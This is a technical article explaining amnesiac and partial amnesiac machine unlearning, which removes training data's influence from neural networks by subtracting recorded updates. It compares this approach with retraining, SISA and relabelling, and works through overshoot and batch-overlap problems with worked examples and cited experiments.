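# Partial amnesiac unlearning: undoing only part of the recorded training updates

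## Removing training data from a trained network

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained machine-learning model. It is needed when a person asks a company to erase data already used for training, or when a developer discovers that part of a dataset was wrong or malicious. Partial amnesiac unlearning is one technique for neural networks. During training, the developer saves part of the change that each step makes to the network. To unlearn data, the developer finds the steps that involved it and subtracts their saved changes from the finished network. Gogineni and Nadimi proposed the technique in *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2025) as a gentler form of the method in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020), which subtracts the changes whole.

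The target data are the training examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retained data are all the other training examples.

### How training builds up the parameters

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. An image classifier, for instance, takes in pixels and puts out a probability for each class of object. Training starts from random parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct labels, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter rises. Each training step therefore moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction:

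w_new = w_old − α × gradient

Here w stands for all the parameters together, and the learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the step size.

Computing the gradient over a whole dataset at every step would be slow, so developers split the data into small batches and apply the rule once per batch. One pass through all the batches is an epoch. The MNIST collection of handwritten digits, a standard benchmark in this field, has 60,000 training images. With batches of 32, an epoch takes 1,875 steps, and each image contributes to one of them along with 31 others. After ten epochs, the network has been updated 18,750 times, and each image has contributed to ten of those updates.

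Each update is just an amount added to the parameters, so Graves and colleagues write the finished network as a sum:

w_final = w_start + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

where Δ_t is the change made at step t and T is the number of steps. This is bookkeeping, and it holds exactly. It also makes removal look easier than it is, because the terms of the sum depend on one another.

A model with one parameter, w, can show this. Its loss on a number x is ½(w − x)², so the gradient is w − x. The learning rate α is 0.5, w starts at 0, and the model trains on three batches that hold one number each, first 4, then 10, then 2. The updates are +2, +4 and −2, so w ends at 0 + 2 + 4 − 2 = 4. If the 10 is left out, w is 2 instead of 6 when the model reaches the last batch, and the update from that batch is 0 instead of −2. Training on the 10 therefore changed the update from a batch that did not contain it.

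The same thing happens in a deep network, with millions of parameters and thousands of steps. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, list it among the reasons removal is hard. They add that batches come in random order, so two training runs on the same data give different networks. They also say that nobody has an efficient way to measure what one example did to the parameters. The known estimates need second derivatives of the training procedure, which take a lot of computation.

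### Why deleting the record is not enough

Deleting a photograph from a company's storage does not change the parameters of a network already trained on it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the privacy regulators of the EU's member states, wrote in a formal opinion that information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to give out personal data, and that someone may be able to extract it (EDPB, 2024). CNIL, the French data protection authority, describes the contribution of each piece of data to a neural network as diffuse in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), and says methods to trace it are still at the research stage. Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* that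 image networks use the same filters for many classes, so altering them to forget one class can harm the others.

Traces of training data left in a network can harm people, and researchers use two attacks to demonstrate this. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a particular example was in its training data. Graves and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bankruptcy risk, where learning that someone's record was in the training set could expose that person's financial history. A model inversion attack uses a trained model to reconstruct what a class, or even a single training example, looks like. Against an image classifier, the attacker can start from a blank or noisy picture and adjust its pixels step by step until the model assigns it to the chosen class with high confidence.

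The legal reason for removal comes mainly from Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The article entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. These include unlawful processing, and withdrawn consent if the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board counted erasure among the GDPR rights that people exercise most often.

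Article 17 does not mention trained models, and how far it applies to them is disputed. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), an expert report that the EDPB commissioned but does not necessarily endorse, interprets Article 17 as requiring deletion of both the data and its influence on the model. The surest way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the data. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some legal scholars think a person can demand retraining, because no other method has a proven guarantee. It contrasts this with CNIL's view that the high cost of retraining may justify a refusal. CNIL's position is more guarded than that suggests. In its example, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model, and CNIL weighs the cost of retraining against the sensitivity of the data and the harm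 that disclosure would do. According to the EDPB, if a developer unlawfully used personal data to develop a model, regulators may order the erasure of the whole training set or the model itself, though they may take into account that the developer could retrain instead.

Removal also has uses outside privacy law. An attacker who slips malicious examples into a training set can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness to exploit later. Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) cite removing such poisoned data as a security reason for unlearning. Gogineni and Nadimi also cite outdated data, which a model in a changing environment may need to discard. These uses may not require removing every trace of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues leave poisoning out of their study because a developer with poisoned data needs to undo the damage to the model's accuracy, whereas a person who invokes a right to erasure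 wants no trace left.

### Retraining, exact removal and approximate removal

The simplest remedy is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on only the retained data. This retrained model is the usual standard of comparison for every other method. It was not trained on any target examples, so none can have influenced it.

Because training is random, however, there is no single retrained model to compare with. Bourtoule and colleagues instead compare the distribution of models produced by repeatedly training on all the data and then applying the removal method with the distribution produced by repeatedly training without the target data. Removal is exact if the two distributions are the same, and approximate if they are only similar. Exact removal has to be certified from the procedure, not by inspecting a finished model's parameters, because different datasets can lead to the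 same parameters and the same dataset can lead to different ones.

Differential privacy, a training technique that caps how much any one example can change the model, is no substitute for removing training data. The cap must be above zero for the model to learn anything, so each example can still influence the model.

Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters until the network behaves roughly as though it had never been trained on the target data. The 2020 amnesiac method is approximate, although *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy technologies, classifies it as exact removal.

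### SISA: retraining only a part

The main exact alternative to full retraining is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each one independently. All the models vote on how to classify a new input. Each example influences only one model, so removing it requires retraining only that model. In *Teaching Machines to Unlearn*, Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot calculate that with a million examples in ten shards, removing one example means retraining on 99,999 examples instead of 999,999.

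Slicing further reduces the amount of retraining. The developer divides each shard into slices, trains first on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, saving a copy of the parameters before adding each new slice. Retraining can then restart from the last copy saved before the target example was added. With five slices and the same number of epochs at each stage, training on a shard takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units of work. Removing an example from the last slice takes 5 units, while removing one from the first requires all 15. The average over the five slices is 11 units, a speed-up of about 1.4. With more slices the average speed-up approaches 1.5, so most of the gain comes from sharding.

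The shards also carry most of the price, because each model sees only a fraction of the data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues measured these results against retraining from scratch:

| Dataset | Removal requests | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 |
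| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. On such hard tasks, the accuracy loss shrank to about 2 points when the shard models started from a network already trained on other data. Gogineni and Nadimi ran SISA with 8 shards of 4 slices each on twelve combinations of dataset and network, removing one class each time. In all twelve, SISA was 1.6 to 16 points less accurate than full retraining on the retained classes.

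The saving also shrinks as requests accumulate. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping once the number of requests reaches about three times the number of shards. With 20 shards, that is about 60 requests, which leave fewer than one shard untouched on average if they fall at random. Finally, a developer has to choose SISA before training begins, so it can't help with requests to remove data from a network that was trained the ordinary way.

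### Removing a class and removing scattered examples

A removal request can cover a whole class or scattered examples from many classes. In some face-recognition systems, Shrishak notes, each person is a class, so one person's request can remove an entire class. A patient who withdraws a scan from a diagnostic model's training data removes only one example, and the class remains.

The right accuracy on removed data depends on whether a whole class or a few scattered examples were removed. A model retrained without a class has not learned to predict it, so its accuracy on that class should be at or near zero, for training examples and new ones alike. A model retrained without a few scattered examples will still get most of them right, because it has learned from similar ones. For example, if a digit classifier recognises 97% of new sevens and its developer retrains it without 100 ordinary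 sevens, the new model should still recognise about 97 of those 100. An unlearning method that drove that number to zero would not match retraining, and might even make the removed examples stand out. Much of the evidence on partial amnesiac unlearning comes from class removal, so it does not carry over directly to privacy requests, which often concern a single record.

Removing a class is awkward in ordinary SISA too. If the developer fills the shards at random, every shard holds examples of every class, so removing one class means retraining every model. Mahi and colleagues therefore assign each class to a single shard. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used two shards with five classes each, so removing a class required retraining only one of the two models. But their slices also held different classes, and training a model on a new slice made it lose what it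 had learned from earlier ones. They had to mix old examples back in. Accuracy was 69.7% when they replayed 20% of the earlier data and 73.1% when they replayed 30%.

### Three aims in tension

A removal method has to forget the target data, keep the network's performance on everything else, and take much less computation than retraining. Meeting any two of these requirements is easy. Replacing all the parameters with random numbers forgets the data completely and takes almost no computation, but it leaves a useless network. Leaving the network unchanged keeps its performance and takes no computation, but it forgets nothing. Retraining without the target data forgets it and performs as well as the retained data allow, but it takes the full computation. Bourtoule and colleagues observe that even a retrained model loses accuracy if the removed examples were numerous or especially typical of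 their class, so the original network is not always a fair baseline for judging how well performance was kept.

Approximate methods need little computation, but they leave some of the data's influence in place, damage the network to some extent, or both. The damage can grow steeply with the amount of data removed, which Graßhoff and colleagues call catastrophic unlearning. It also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy. Graßhoff and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether an organisation may refuse an erasure request on the ground that removal would ruin its model.

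## Undoing every update that touched the data: the 2020 method

In 2020, Graves and colleagues proposed two methods for removing data from a neural network. In one, which they named amnesiac unlearning, the developer subtracts whole updates. This is a full reversal, whereas a partial reversal subtracts only some entries of those updates, or only a fraction of them. In the other, which they named unlearning and which is more clearly called the relabelling method, the developer trains the network on the target data with wrong labels. Later authors often cite the paper as 2021, because the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published it in May of that year.

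### What the developer records and subtracts

During training, the developer keeps two records. The first lists which examples went into which batch, in any convenient form, such as an index from each example or class to its batches. The second stores each batch's recorded update, which is the change that batch made to the parameters. If the developer knows that only some of the data might need to be removed, such as the records of customers in the EU, they can save updates only from the batches that contain such data.

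When a removal request arrives, the developer looks up the affected batches, meaning all those that contained at least one target example, in every epoch. The developer then subtracts their recorded updates from the finished parameters:

w_reversed = w_final − (sum of Δ_s over all affected batches s)

The method only subtracts stored updates, so it needs no new gradients and no access to the target data. In the earlier MNIST example, removing one image would mean subtracting ten of the 18,750 updates. Afterwards, the stored updates must also be deleted, because the target data helped produce them.

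The formula removes the affected batches from the sum, but the result is not the network that training without them would have produced, because each update depends on the ones before it. Graves and colleagues acknowledge this. The one-parameter model that trained on 4, then 10, then 2 shows how large the error can be. It ended at 4, and its update from the 10 was +4. Subtracting that update leaves 0. A model trained only on the 4 and the 2 would have ended at 2, so the reversed model is as far from the right answer as the original was.

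Graves and colleagues expect the difference to be small if few batches are affected. They recommend the method for removing a single person's record, calling it "laser-focused" for that purpose. If many batches are affected, they add repair fine-tuning, which is brief further training on the retained data to bring accuracy back up.

The method works only if the developer saved the updates from the start, so, like SISA, it has to be planned for. Graves and colleagues say that their methods, unlike SISA, focus on networks that have already been trained, but this is true of relabelling and not of full reversal. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, object both to the need to plan ahead and to the overhead of storing an update for every batch. Graves and colleagues concede that the storage can be large, but argue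 that it is usually less of a burden than retraining.

### The relabelling method

Relabelling needs no records from training. To remove a whole class, the developer gives every example in it a random wrong label and briefly trains the network further on the altered dataset. To remove a few examples, the developer replaces each with a few copies that have random wrong labels, then again trains briefly. The wrong labels are meant to disrupt what the network learned about the target data until it retains nothing useful about them.

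The developer has to keep the target data until this training is finished. Graves and colleagues think the law allows this, because an organisation has up to a month to act on an erasure request.

### Accuracy after removal

Graves and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers. They used MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. For comparison, they continued training the finished network without the target data, expecting it to gradually forget that data. They call this naive retraining. They did not retrain a model from scratch, which is the usual standard, so the experiments don't measure how close either method comes to it.

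On MNIST, continued training only slowly lowered target accuracy (the share of target-class images classified correctly, here on test images). Relabelling and full reversal both lowered it very fast. Full reversal also slightly lowered retained accuracy, the same measure for the other classes, but a small amount of repair fine-tuning corrected this.

The differences were clearer on CIFAR-100. After ten epochs of continued training, the network still recognised about 40% of the target images. With relabelling, target accuracy was very low within two epochs and almost nil after five, while retained accuracy stayed high. Full reversal removed the network's ability to recognise the target images before any further training. It also reduced retained accuracy more than on MNIST, but the network again recovered quickly with a little fine-tuning. Graves and colleagues attribute the loss to the number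 of updates they undid, about 6% of all batches.

They then measured the damage by undoing more and more batches and testing the network on all classes, averaging over ten runs. Accuracy stayed close to its original level when they undid at most 1% of the batches and dropped quickly beyond that, though repair fine-tuning could restore it. They recommend full reversal for small removals and relabelling, which did not need the repair, for large ones.

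### Attacks on the altered networks

A network can misclassify every target image and still hold information about them, so Graves and colleagues also attacked the networks. They assumed an attacker who can inspect all the parameters of the current version but has never had an earlier one. This assumption matters a great deal for full reversal because, by the formula above, the original network's parameters minus the reversed network's equal the sum of the recorded updates from the affected batches. An attacker with a copy of the original could therefore recover that sum by subtraction, at least if the developer released the reversed network without repair fine-tuning.

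The first attack was model inversion, with the digit 3 in MNIST as the target class. Graves and colleagues modified the standard attack to work on a deep convolutional network. They started each attempt from slight random noise instead of a blank image, cleaned up the picture only once every 500 to 1,000 steps, and ran the attack for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping when progress slowed. Because the results varied, they made several attempts on each network and kept the pictures that looked most like a 3. They judged the likeness by eye because they knew of no good measure of how recognisable such an image is.

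After ten epochs of continued training on the other digits, the attack still produced somewhat recognisable 3s. Relabelling stopped this almost at once. Full reversal did worse on this test. The pictures were dark and jumbled but still seemed to hint at the general shape of a 3, and they became almost unrecognisable only after five to ten epochs of further training without that digit. Graves and colleagues took this as a sign that full reversal is better suited to removing a few data points than a whole class.

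The second attack was membership inference on a set of individual CIFAR-100 images. The attacker first trains shadow models, which imitate the target network, on data the attacker controls. Because the attacker knows which images were used to train these models, their outputs can be used to train an attack network to distinguish training images from new ones. Graves and colleagues used 16 shadow models, each trained for ten epochs like the target network, and built a separate attack network for each class.

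They measured recall, the share of the target images that the attack correctly identified as training data:

| Stage | Continued training | Relabelling | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| After removal, before further training | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0 |
| After 1 epoch of further training | 0.092 | 0 | 0 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |
| After 3 epochs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

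At the second stage, the network in the first two columns is unchanged because the developer has only changed the dataset. Full reversal is the only one of the three methods that works without further training, and here it reduced recall from 0.975 to 0 in one step.

This is the paper's strongest result for full reversal, but the attack was easy to defeat. One epoch of continued training, which Graves and colleagues regard as inadequate protection, cut the attack's recall by nine-tenths. They also do not report its recall against a network that never trained on the images, which a good removal method should match. An attack that always answered "not in the training data" would also have zero recall.

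### How many batches a request affects

Full reversal keeps the network accurate only if it undoes few batches, so its usefulness depends on how many batches a request affects. This can be worked out. Let q be the target data's share of the training set and m the number of examples in a batch. If the developer shuffles the data, each place in a batch has a chance of 1 − q of holding a retained example. All m places hold retained examples with a chance of about (1 − q)^m, and the share of affected batches is therefore

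1 − (1 − q)^m

(The formula treats the places as independent, which is accurate enough when the dataset is much larger than a batch.) For a training set of 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-100's, it gives these shares:

| Target data | Batches of 6 | Batches of 32 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 image | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.26% |
| 50 scattered images (0.1%) | 0.6% | 3.2% | 12% |
| One class in 100 (1%) | 5.9% | 27.5% | 72.4% |
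| One class in 10 (10%) | 46.9% | 96.6% | over 99.99% |

Removing a single image is no problem at any of these batch sizes, but the 1% allowance covers only a few images when batches are large. With batches of 128, an epoch on CIFAR-100 has 391 batches, so the allowance is about four batches. Four scattered images will usually fall into four different batches and use it up, whether they come in one request or in four requests from different people. With batches of 32, the allowance covers about 16 images. Gogineni and Nadimi likewise note that full reversal harms retained accuracy more when the batches are larger.

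At the other extreme, suppose the target class makes up a tenth of the data and each batch holds 128 examples. The chance that a batch contains no target example is then about one in 700,000, so in practice every batch is affected. The developer would subtract every update made since training began, leaving w_start, the random parameters from before the first step. This would remove everything the network had learned, including the target class. Repair fine-tuning would then be retraining from scratch on the retained data, so the method would save no computation.

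This does not fit what Graves and colleagues report. They undid every batch that contained a 3, a digit that makes up about a tenth of MNIST, and describe only a slight dip in retained accuracy. A network reset to random parameters would classify only about one digit in ten correctly. An inversion attack on it would also find no trace of a 3, but the images from their attack seemed to show a faint one.

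The 6% figure for CIFAR-100 is just as puzzling. The sudden collapse in target accuracy suggests that the target was one whole class. If so, q is 1%, and the formula gives 6% only for batches of about six images, which is smaller than developers usually use to train a network like ResNet18. Perhaps the images were not shuffled. If all 500 images of a class sat together in batches of 128, only about 1% of the batches would be affected, and partial grouping could give any share between that and the 72% expected with full shuffling. Or perhaps the reversal covered only part of the training. With batches of around 90, undoing the affected batches from one epoch in ten would also remove about 6% of all updates, but it would leave nine-tenths of the target class's updates in the network.

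Graves and colleagues do not give a batch size or say whether they shuffled the data. The overview of their code repository, by Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, lists three notebooks, for the accuracy tests, the membership attack and the inversion attack, but does not describe how the batches were formed or logged. It is therefore unclear what the 6% refers to. Even with grouping, the method would not work for large removals, because a class that makes up a tenth of the data must appear in at least a tenth of the batches, which is ten times the share that the network could lose without harm.

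Gogineni and Nadimi's test of full reversal raises the same problem. They removed the digit 3 from three networks trained on MNIST for eight epochs with batches of 128. After full reversal without repair, the networks still classified between 52% and 68% of the retained digits correctly. If the batches had been shuffled and every affected update undone, accuracy should have fallen to about 10%, so they too must have grouped the data in some way or undone only some of the affected updates.

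The membership attack raises a similar doubt about scattered images. Graves and colleagues do not say how many images they targeted, but their recall values, printed to eight decimal places, match 116, 11 and 7 out of 119. If 119 target images were scattered over shuffled batches of 128, full reversal would have undone about 26% of all updates. Their own measurements indicate that this is far more than the network could lose without a serious drop in accuracy. They do not report this network's accuracy when recall reached zero, so the attack may have failed partly because the network no longer worked well.

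### What "Amnesiac" means in benchmark tables

Many later papers compare a new unlearning method with a baseline called "Amnesiac" and cite Graves and colleagues for it. In most of the papers examined here, that baseline is relabelling, so its scores are not evidence of how well full reversal works.

Foster and colleagues state that Graves and colleagues presented two methods, only one of which can be applied to a finished network. They call that one "amnesiac" and describe it as relabelling. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, also describe "Amnesiac learning" as fine-tuning with random labels on the target data. They chose it because, unlike full reversal, it places no constraints on how the original network was trained. Relabelling makes sense for a benchmark, since researchers usually start from finished networks that have no stored updates, but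 the name has misled readers since.

The confusion matters because the two methods fail in different ways. In one test, Chundawat and colleagues tried to remove 50 randomly chosen examples from a network that detects epileptic seizures. The original network classified 98% of those examples correctly, a retrained model 70%, and the "Amnesiac" baseline only 30%. Chundawat and colleagues warn that such unusually low accuracy on certain examples may reveal that somebody tried to remove them. The baseline's accuracy is so low because it teaches the network wrong answers. Full reversal involves no such training, and when it fails, it typically lowers accuracy on retained and target data alike.

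More recent work also treats amnesiac unlearning as relabelling. In *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024), the "Amnesiac" rows are for a method that assigns incorrect labels to the target data. *Models Designed to Forget*, by Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), cites the 2020 paper only as an example of label perturbation and does not mention subtracting updates. In Gogineni and Nadimi's paper, by contrast, "amnesiac unlearning" always means full reversal, and relabelling appears separately as "label-flipping".

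In some tables, it is unclear which method "Amnesiac" refers to. In *Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning* (Huang, Foo and Liu, 2024), it is probably either relabelling or a reversal followed by a great deal of repair. After unlearning a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training images, the "Amnesiac" network classified 92.0% of test images correctly, against 94.3% for a retrained model. With shuffled batches of ordinary size, full reversal would have undone almost every update and left a network no more accurate than chance, and reaching 92% from there would have required training it nearly from scratch. The paper does list "Amnesiac" and "RandL" (random labels) as separate baselines, which suggests full reversal. It also leaves "Amnesiac" out of one comparison on the ground that it belongs with methods that need information from the original training or all of the retained data.

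## Why full reversal damages the rest of the model

Full reversal harms a network's performance on retained data in two ways. An affected batch usually contains retained examples too, so subtracting its update also removes what the network learned from them. Full reversal also overshoots, because later updates have corrected part of what the affected batch did, and subtracting its whole update removes more than is left. Overshoot would occur even if every affected batch contained only target data.

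### Retained data in the same batches

The gradient for a batch is normally the average of the gradients for its examples. If one image in a batch of 32 is a target, the other 31 gradients come from retained images, and full reversal removes their contributions too. The network keeps some of what it learned from those images, because they also appeared in other batches in other epochs. But the damage grows with the number of affected batches, which rises quickly with the amount of target data.

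A developer could avoid this loss by recording each example's contribution separately and subtracting only those of the target examples, but this takes far more storage and computation. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, note that each contribution is as large as the model, and that computing them separately multiplies the computation needed for the gradients by the batch size. They use mathematical shortcuts to avoid most of this extra storage and computation. Even with perfect records, subtracting the contributions in full would overshoot.

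### Overshoot in a model with one parameter

Take again a model with one parameter w, a loss of ½(w − x)² and a learning rate of 0.5, starting at 0. It trains first on one target example, 10, and then on three retained examples, each equal to 2. Every batch holds one example, so full reversal removes nothing that the model learned from retained data. The table compares this model with one that trains only on the three retained examples:

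| Stage | Trained on everything | Trained without the 10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| After the first 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| After the second 2 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| After the third 2 | 2.375 | 1.75 | 0.625 |

The recorded update from the 10 is +5. Each later step moves w half of the remaining distance towards 2, which halves the gap between the two models. After three such steps, (1 − 0.5)³ = 1/8 of the original +5 remains, which is 0.625.

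Full reversal subtracts the whole recorded update of 5 and leaves w at −2.625. The retrained model is at 1.75, so the reversed model is 4.375 away from it, seven times as far as the original model was. The loss on a retained example rises from 0.07 to 10.7. Subtracting only one eighth of the update gives exactly the retrained value.

The right fraction of the update to undo depends on when the model trained on the target example. If the 10 had come last, no later step would have corrected for it, and full reversal would have been exact.

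Both kinds of damage appear if the 10 shares its batch with another 2. The update from that batch is then +3, of which 2.5 comes from the 10 and 0.5 from the 2. After the three later steps, w is 2.125. Full reversal leaves −0.875, and subtracting only the 10's contribution leaves −0.375. The right answer, if the 10 had contributed nothing to its batch, is 1.8125, so most of the error is overshoot. Subtracting one eighth of the 10's contribution gives exactly 1.8125.

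### What survives in a network with many parameters

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, worked out the same rule for models with many parameters. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the batch-by-batch training described earlier. They wanted to find training examples that make a model worse, so they asked how the final parameters would differ if one example had been missing. If an example changed the parameters by e_s at step s, the change that remains after the last step T is approximately

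e_final ≈ (I − αH_T) × … × (I − αH_{s+1}) × e_s

α is the learning rate, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. H_t is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the loss on batch t. It gives the loss's curvature, which is how fast its slope changes as the parameters change. In the one-parameter model the curvature is always 1, so each factor is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

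In a large network, the curvature differs from one direction to another. If it stays at h along some direction, each later step multiplies the surviving change in that direction by 1 − αh. With a learning rate of 0.1, these shares of an update survive:

| Curvature | After 10 later steps | After 100 later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | almost nothing |
| 1 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
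| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.1 | 110% | 270% |

Where the loss is flat, later training does not correct the update, and full reversal removes the right amount. Where the loss curves upwards, less of the update survives the older it is. Where the loss curves downwards, as it can in a neural network, the update grows during later training, and even full reversal removes too little. No single fraction of the update is therefore right to reverse for every direction and every step. If the target example appears in several epochs, Hara and colleagues calculate the surviving effect of each appearance separately and add them up.

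The content of the later batches matters too. Using the same formula and an approximation for the Hessian, Wang and colleagues show that later examples weaken an earlier one's influence most when their gradients are similar to its own. In their example, a language model is trained on a text about quantum computing early in training. That text has little influence on the finished model if many similar texts follow it, and more if few do.

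An update's age alone is a poor guide to how much of its effect survives in the final model. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, on 1% of a text collection called the Pile, and estimated how much each batch influenced the final model's loss. Influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then gradually rose again towards the end. A rule that shrank each update based only on its age would miss the early peak.

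The formula is an approximation because it assumes that the curvature of the loss does not depend on the missing example. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* by retraining models with one example left out of one step, using AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. They ranked the examples by predicted and by true effect on the loss, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. For a small network on MNIST, the correlation was 0.72 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 0.08 at 0.001. A version of the formula adapted to AdamW reached 0.79 and 0.21 at the same two rates. The predictions also became less accurate the more steps remained after the omitted example. The formula explains well why overshoot happens, but at ordinary learning rates it may be too inaccurate to calculate the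 correction.

AdamW creates another problem for any method based on recorded updates. It keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them in each new step, so a target example's gradient also affects the updates from later batches that do not contain it. Full reversal leaves those later updates in place. The update it subtracts for an affected batch also includes gradients from earlier batches, which may have contained only retained data.

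### The expansion in *Unrolling SGD*

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, analysed the same problem specifically for unlearning. They rewrote the parameters after t steps in terms of the starting parameters w₀:

w_t ≈ w₀ − α(g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{t−1}) + (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_{t−1})

Each g_i is the gradient for batch i calculated at w₀, as if the parameters had never moved. These gradients do not depend on one another, so their order makes no difference to the sum. The f terms correct for the fact that the parameters did move:

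f_i = −αH_i × (−α(g₀ + … + g_{i−1}) + f₁ + … + f_{i−1})

The expression in the outer brackets is the distance the parameters have moved before batch i. Multiplying it by the Hessian gives the resulting change in the gradient for that batch. Every correction contains all the earlier ones, so an example that appears early affects every later f term.

In the one-parameter example, the gradients at the start are −10, −2, −2 and −2, so the first sum contributes +8. The corrections are −2.5, −1.75 and −1.375, which add up to −5.625 and bring the total to 2.375, as before. Without the 10, the gradients would contribute +3 and the corrections −1.25. The 10 therefore added 5 through the gradients and took away 4.375 through the corrections, so 0.625 of its effect remains.

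Thudi and colleagues used the expansion to derive single-gradient unlearning, a removal method that takes very little computation. The developer calculates the target example's gradient at the starting parameters and adds αm/b times that gradient to the finished parameters, where m is the number of epochs and b the batch size. This method needs no log of updates and leaves the retained examples' gradients in place. But it deals only with the g terms. In the one-parameter example, it subtracts 5 and leaves −2.625, the same wrong answer as full reversal.

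Removing the target's share of the corrections as well would take too much computation. Thudi and colleagues counted t − 1 Hessian-gradient products that involve the target in the largest part of the corrections alone, and each takes at least as much computation as a gradient. With one example per batch, the work equals all of training. With batches of b examples, it is 1/b of that, which is still a lot for one request, and the count is too low if the example appears more than once.

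#### Distance from the retrained model

Thudi and colleagues judge a removal method by its verification error, the straight-line distance between the parameters after removal and those of a retrained model. In the one-parameter example, the error is 0.625 before removal and 4.375 after full reversal. Networks with nearly the same parameters give nearly the same outputs, so a small error is strong evidence that the removal worked. A large error is harder to interpret, because rearranging the units inside a network can change its parameters a great deal without changing any output. Even two training runs on the same data in the same order can end at different parameters because of rounding in the hardware. Measuring the error also requires a retrained model, which the developer could use instead of the edited one.

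Thudi and colleagues therefore also derived an estimate that needs no retraining, which they call unlearning error. After simplification, it is

α² × σ × (distance from w₀ to w_t) × (t − 1)/2

where σ is the average over training of the largest curvature of the loss. The estimate measures the size of the corrections that a cheap method leaves in place. It grows with longer training, stronger curvature and greater movement of the parameters.

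Thudi and colleagues compared the estimate with the true verification error after full reversal in 104 training set-ups. The correlation was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CIFAR-100. These tests repeated their single-gradient unlearning tests with full reversal. The target was one whole batch, so no retained examples shared it. The result is therefore evidence about overshoot in particular, showing that full reversal ends further from the retrained model in set-ups where the later corrections are larger. They caution that full reversal breaks some assumptions of their theory, because it uses gradients from the middle of training rather than from w₀.

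They also found that a developer can reduce the error in advance by penalising widely spread outputs during training, which makes the network's parameters move less. On DistilBERT, a language model that they trained to classify film reviews, the penalty cut verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 and left accuracy at about 92%. Image classifiers lost more accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a moderate penalty lowered the unlearning error from 132 to 98 and accuracy from 77% to 73%.

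Thudi and colleagues applied full reversal in 27 set-ups and compared the verification error with a score for how confidently an attacker could identify the removed example as training data. The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. A failed membership inference attack, such as the one Graves and colleagues reported after full reversal, is therefore weak evidence that the network is close to a retrained one.

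### How large the damage is in practice

Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared full reversal with retraining from scratch. They trained a network of five fully connected layers on 100 MNIST images of each digit. Training ran for 50 epochs with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.1, and they repeated it from 20 random starting points. They then removed between one and all 100 of the images of the digit 3, either by full reversal or by retraining from the same starting parameters.

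All the accuracies in this table are for training images, averaged over the 20 networks, with standard deviations for full reversal on retained images:

| Images removed | Retained images, retrained | Retained images, full reversal | Removed images, retrained | Removed images, full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% ± 21 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 19% ± 8 | 100% | 0% |
| 25 | 100% | 16% ± 7 | 96% | 0% |
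| 50 | 100% | 11% ± 1 | 89% | 0% |
| 80 | 100% | 12% ± 3 | 57% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 13% ± 3 | 0% | 0% |

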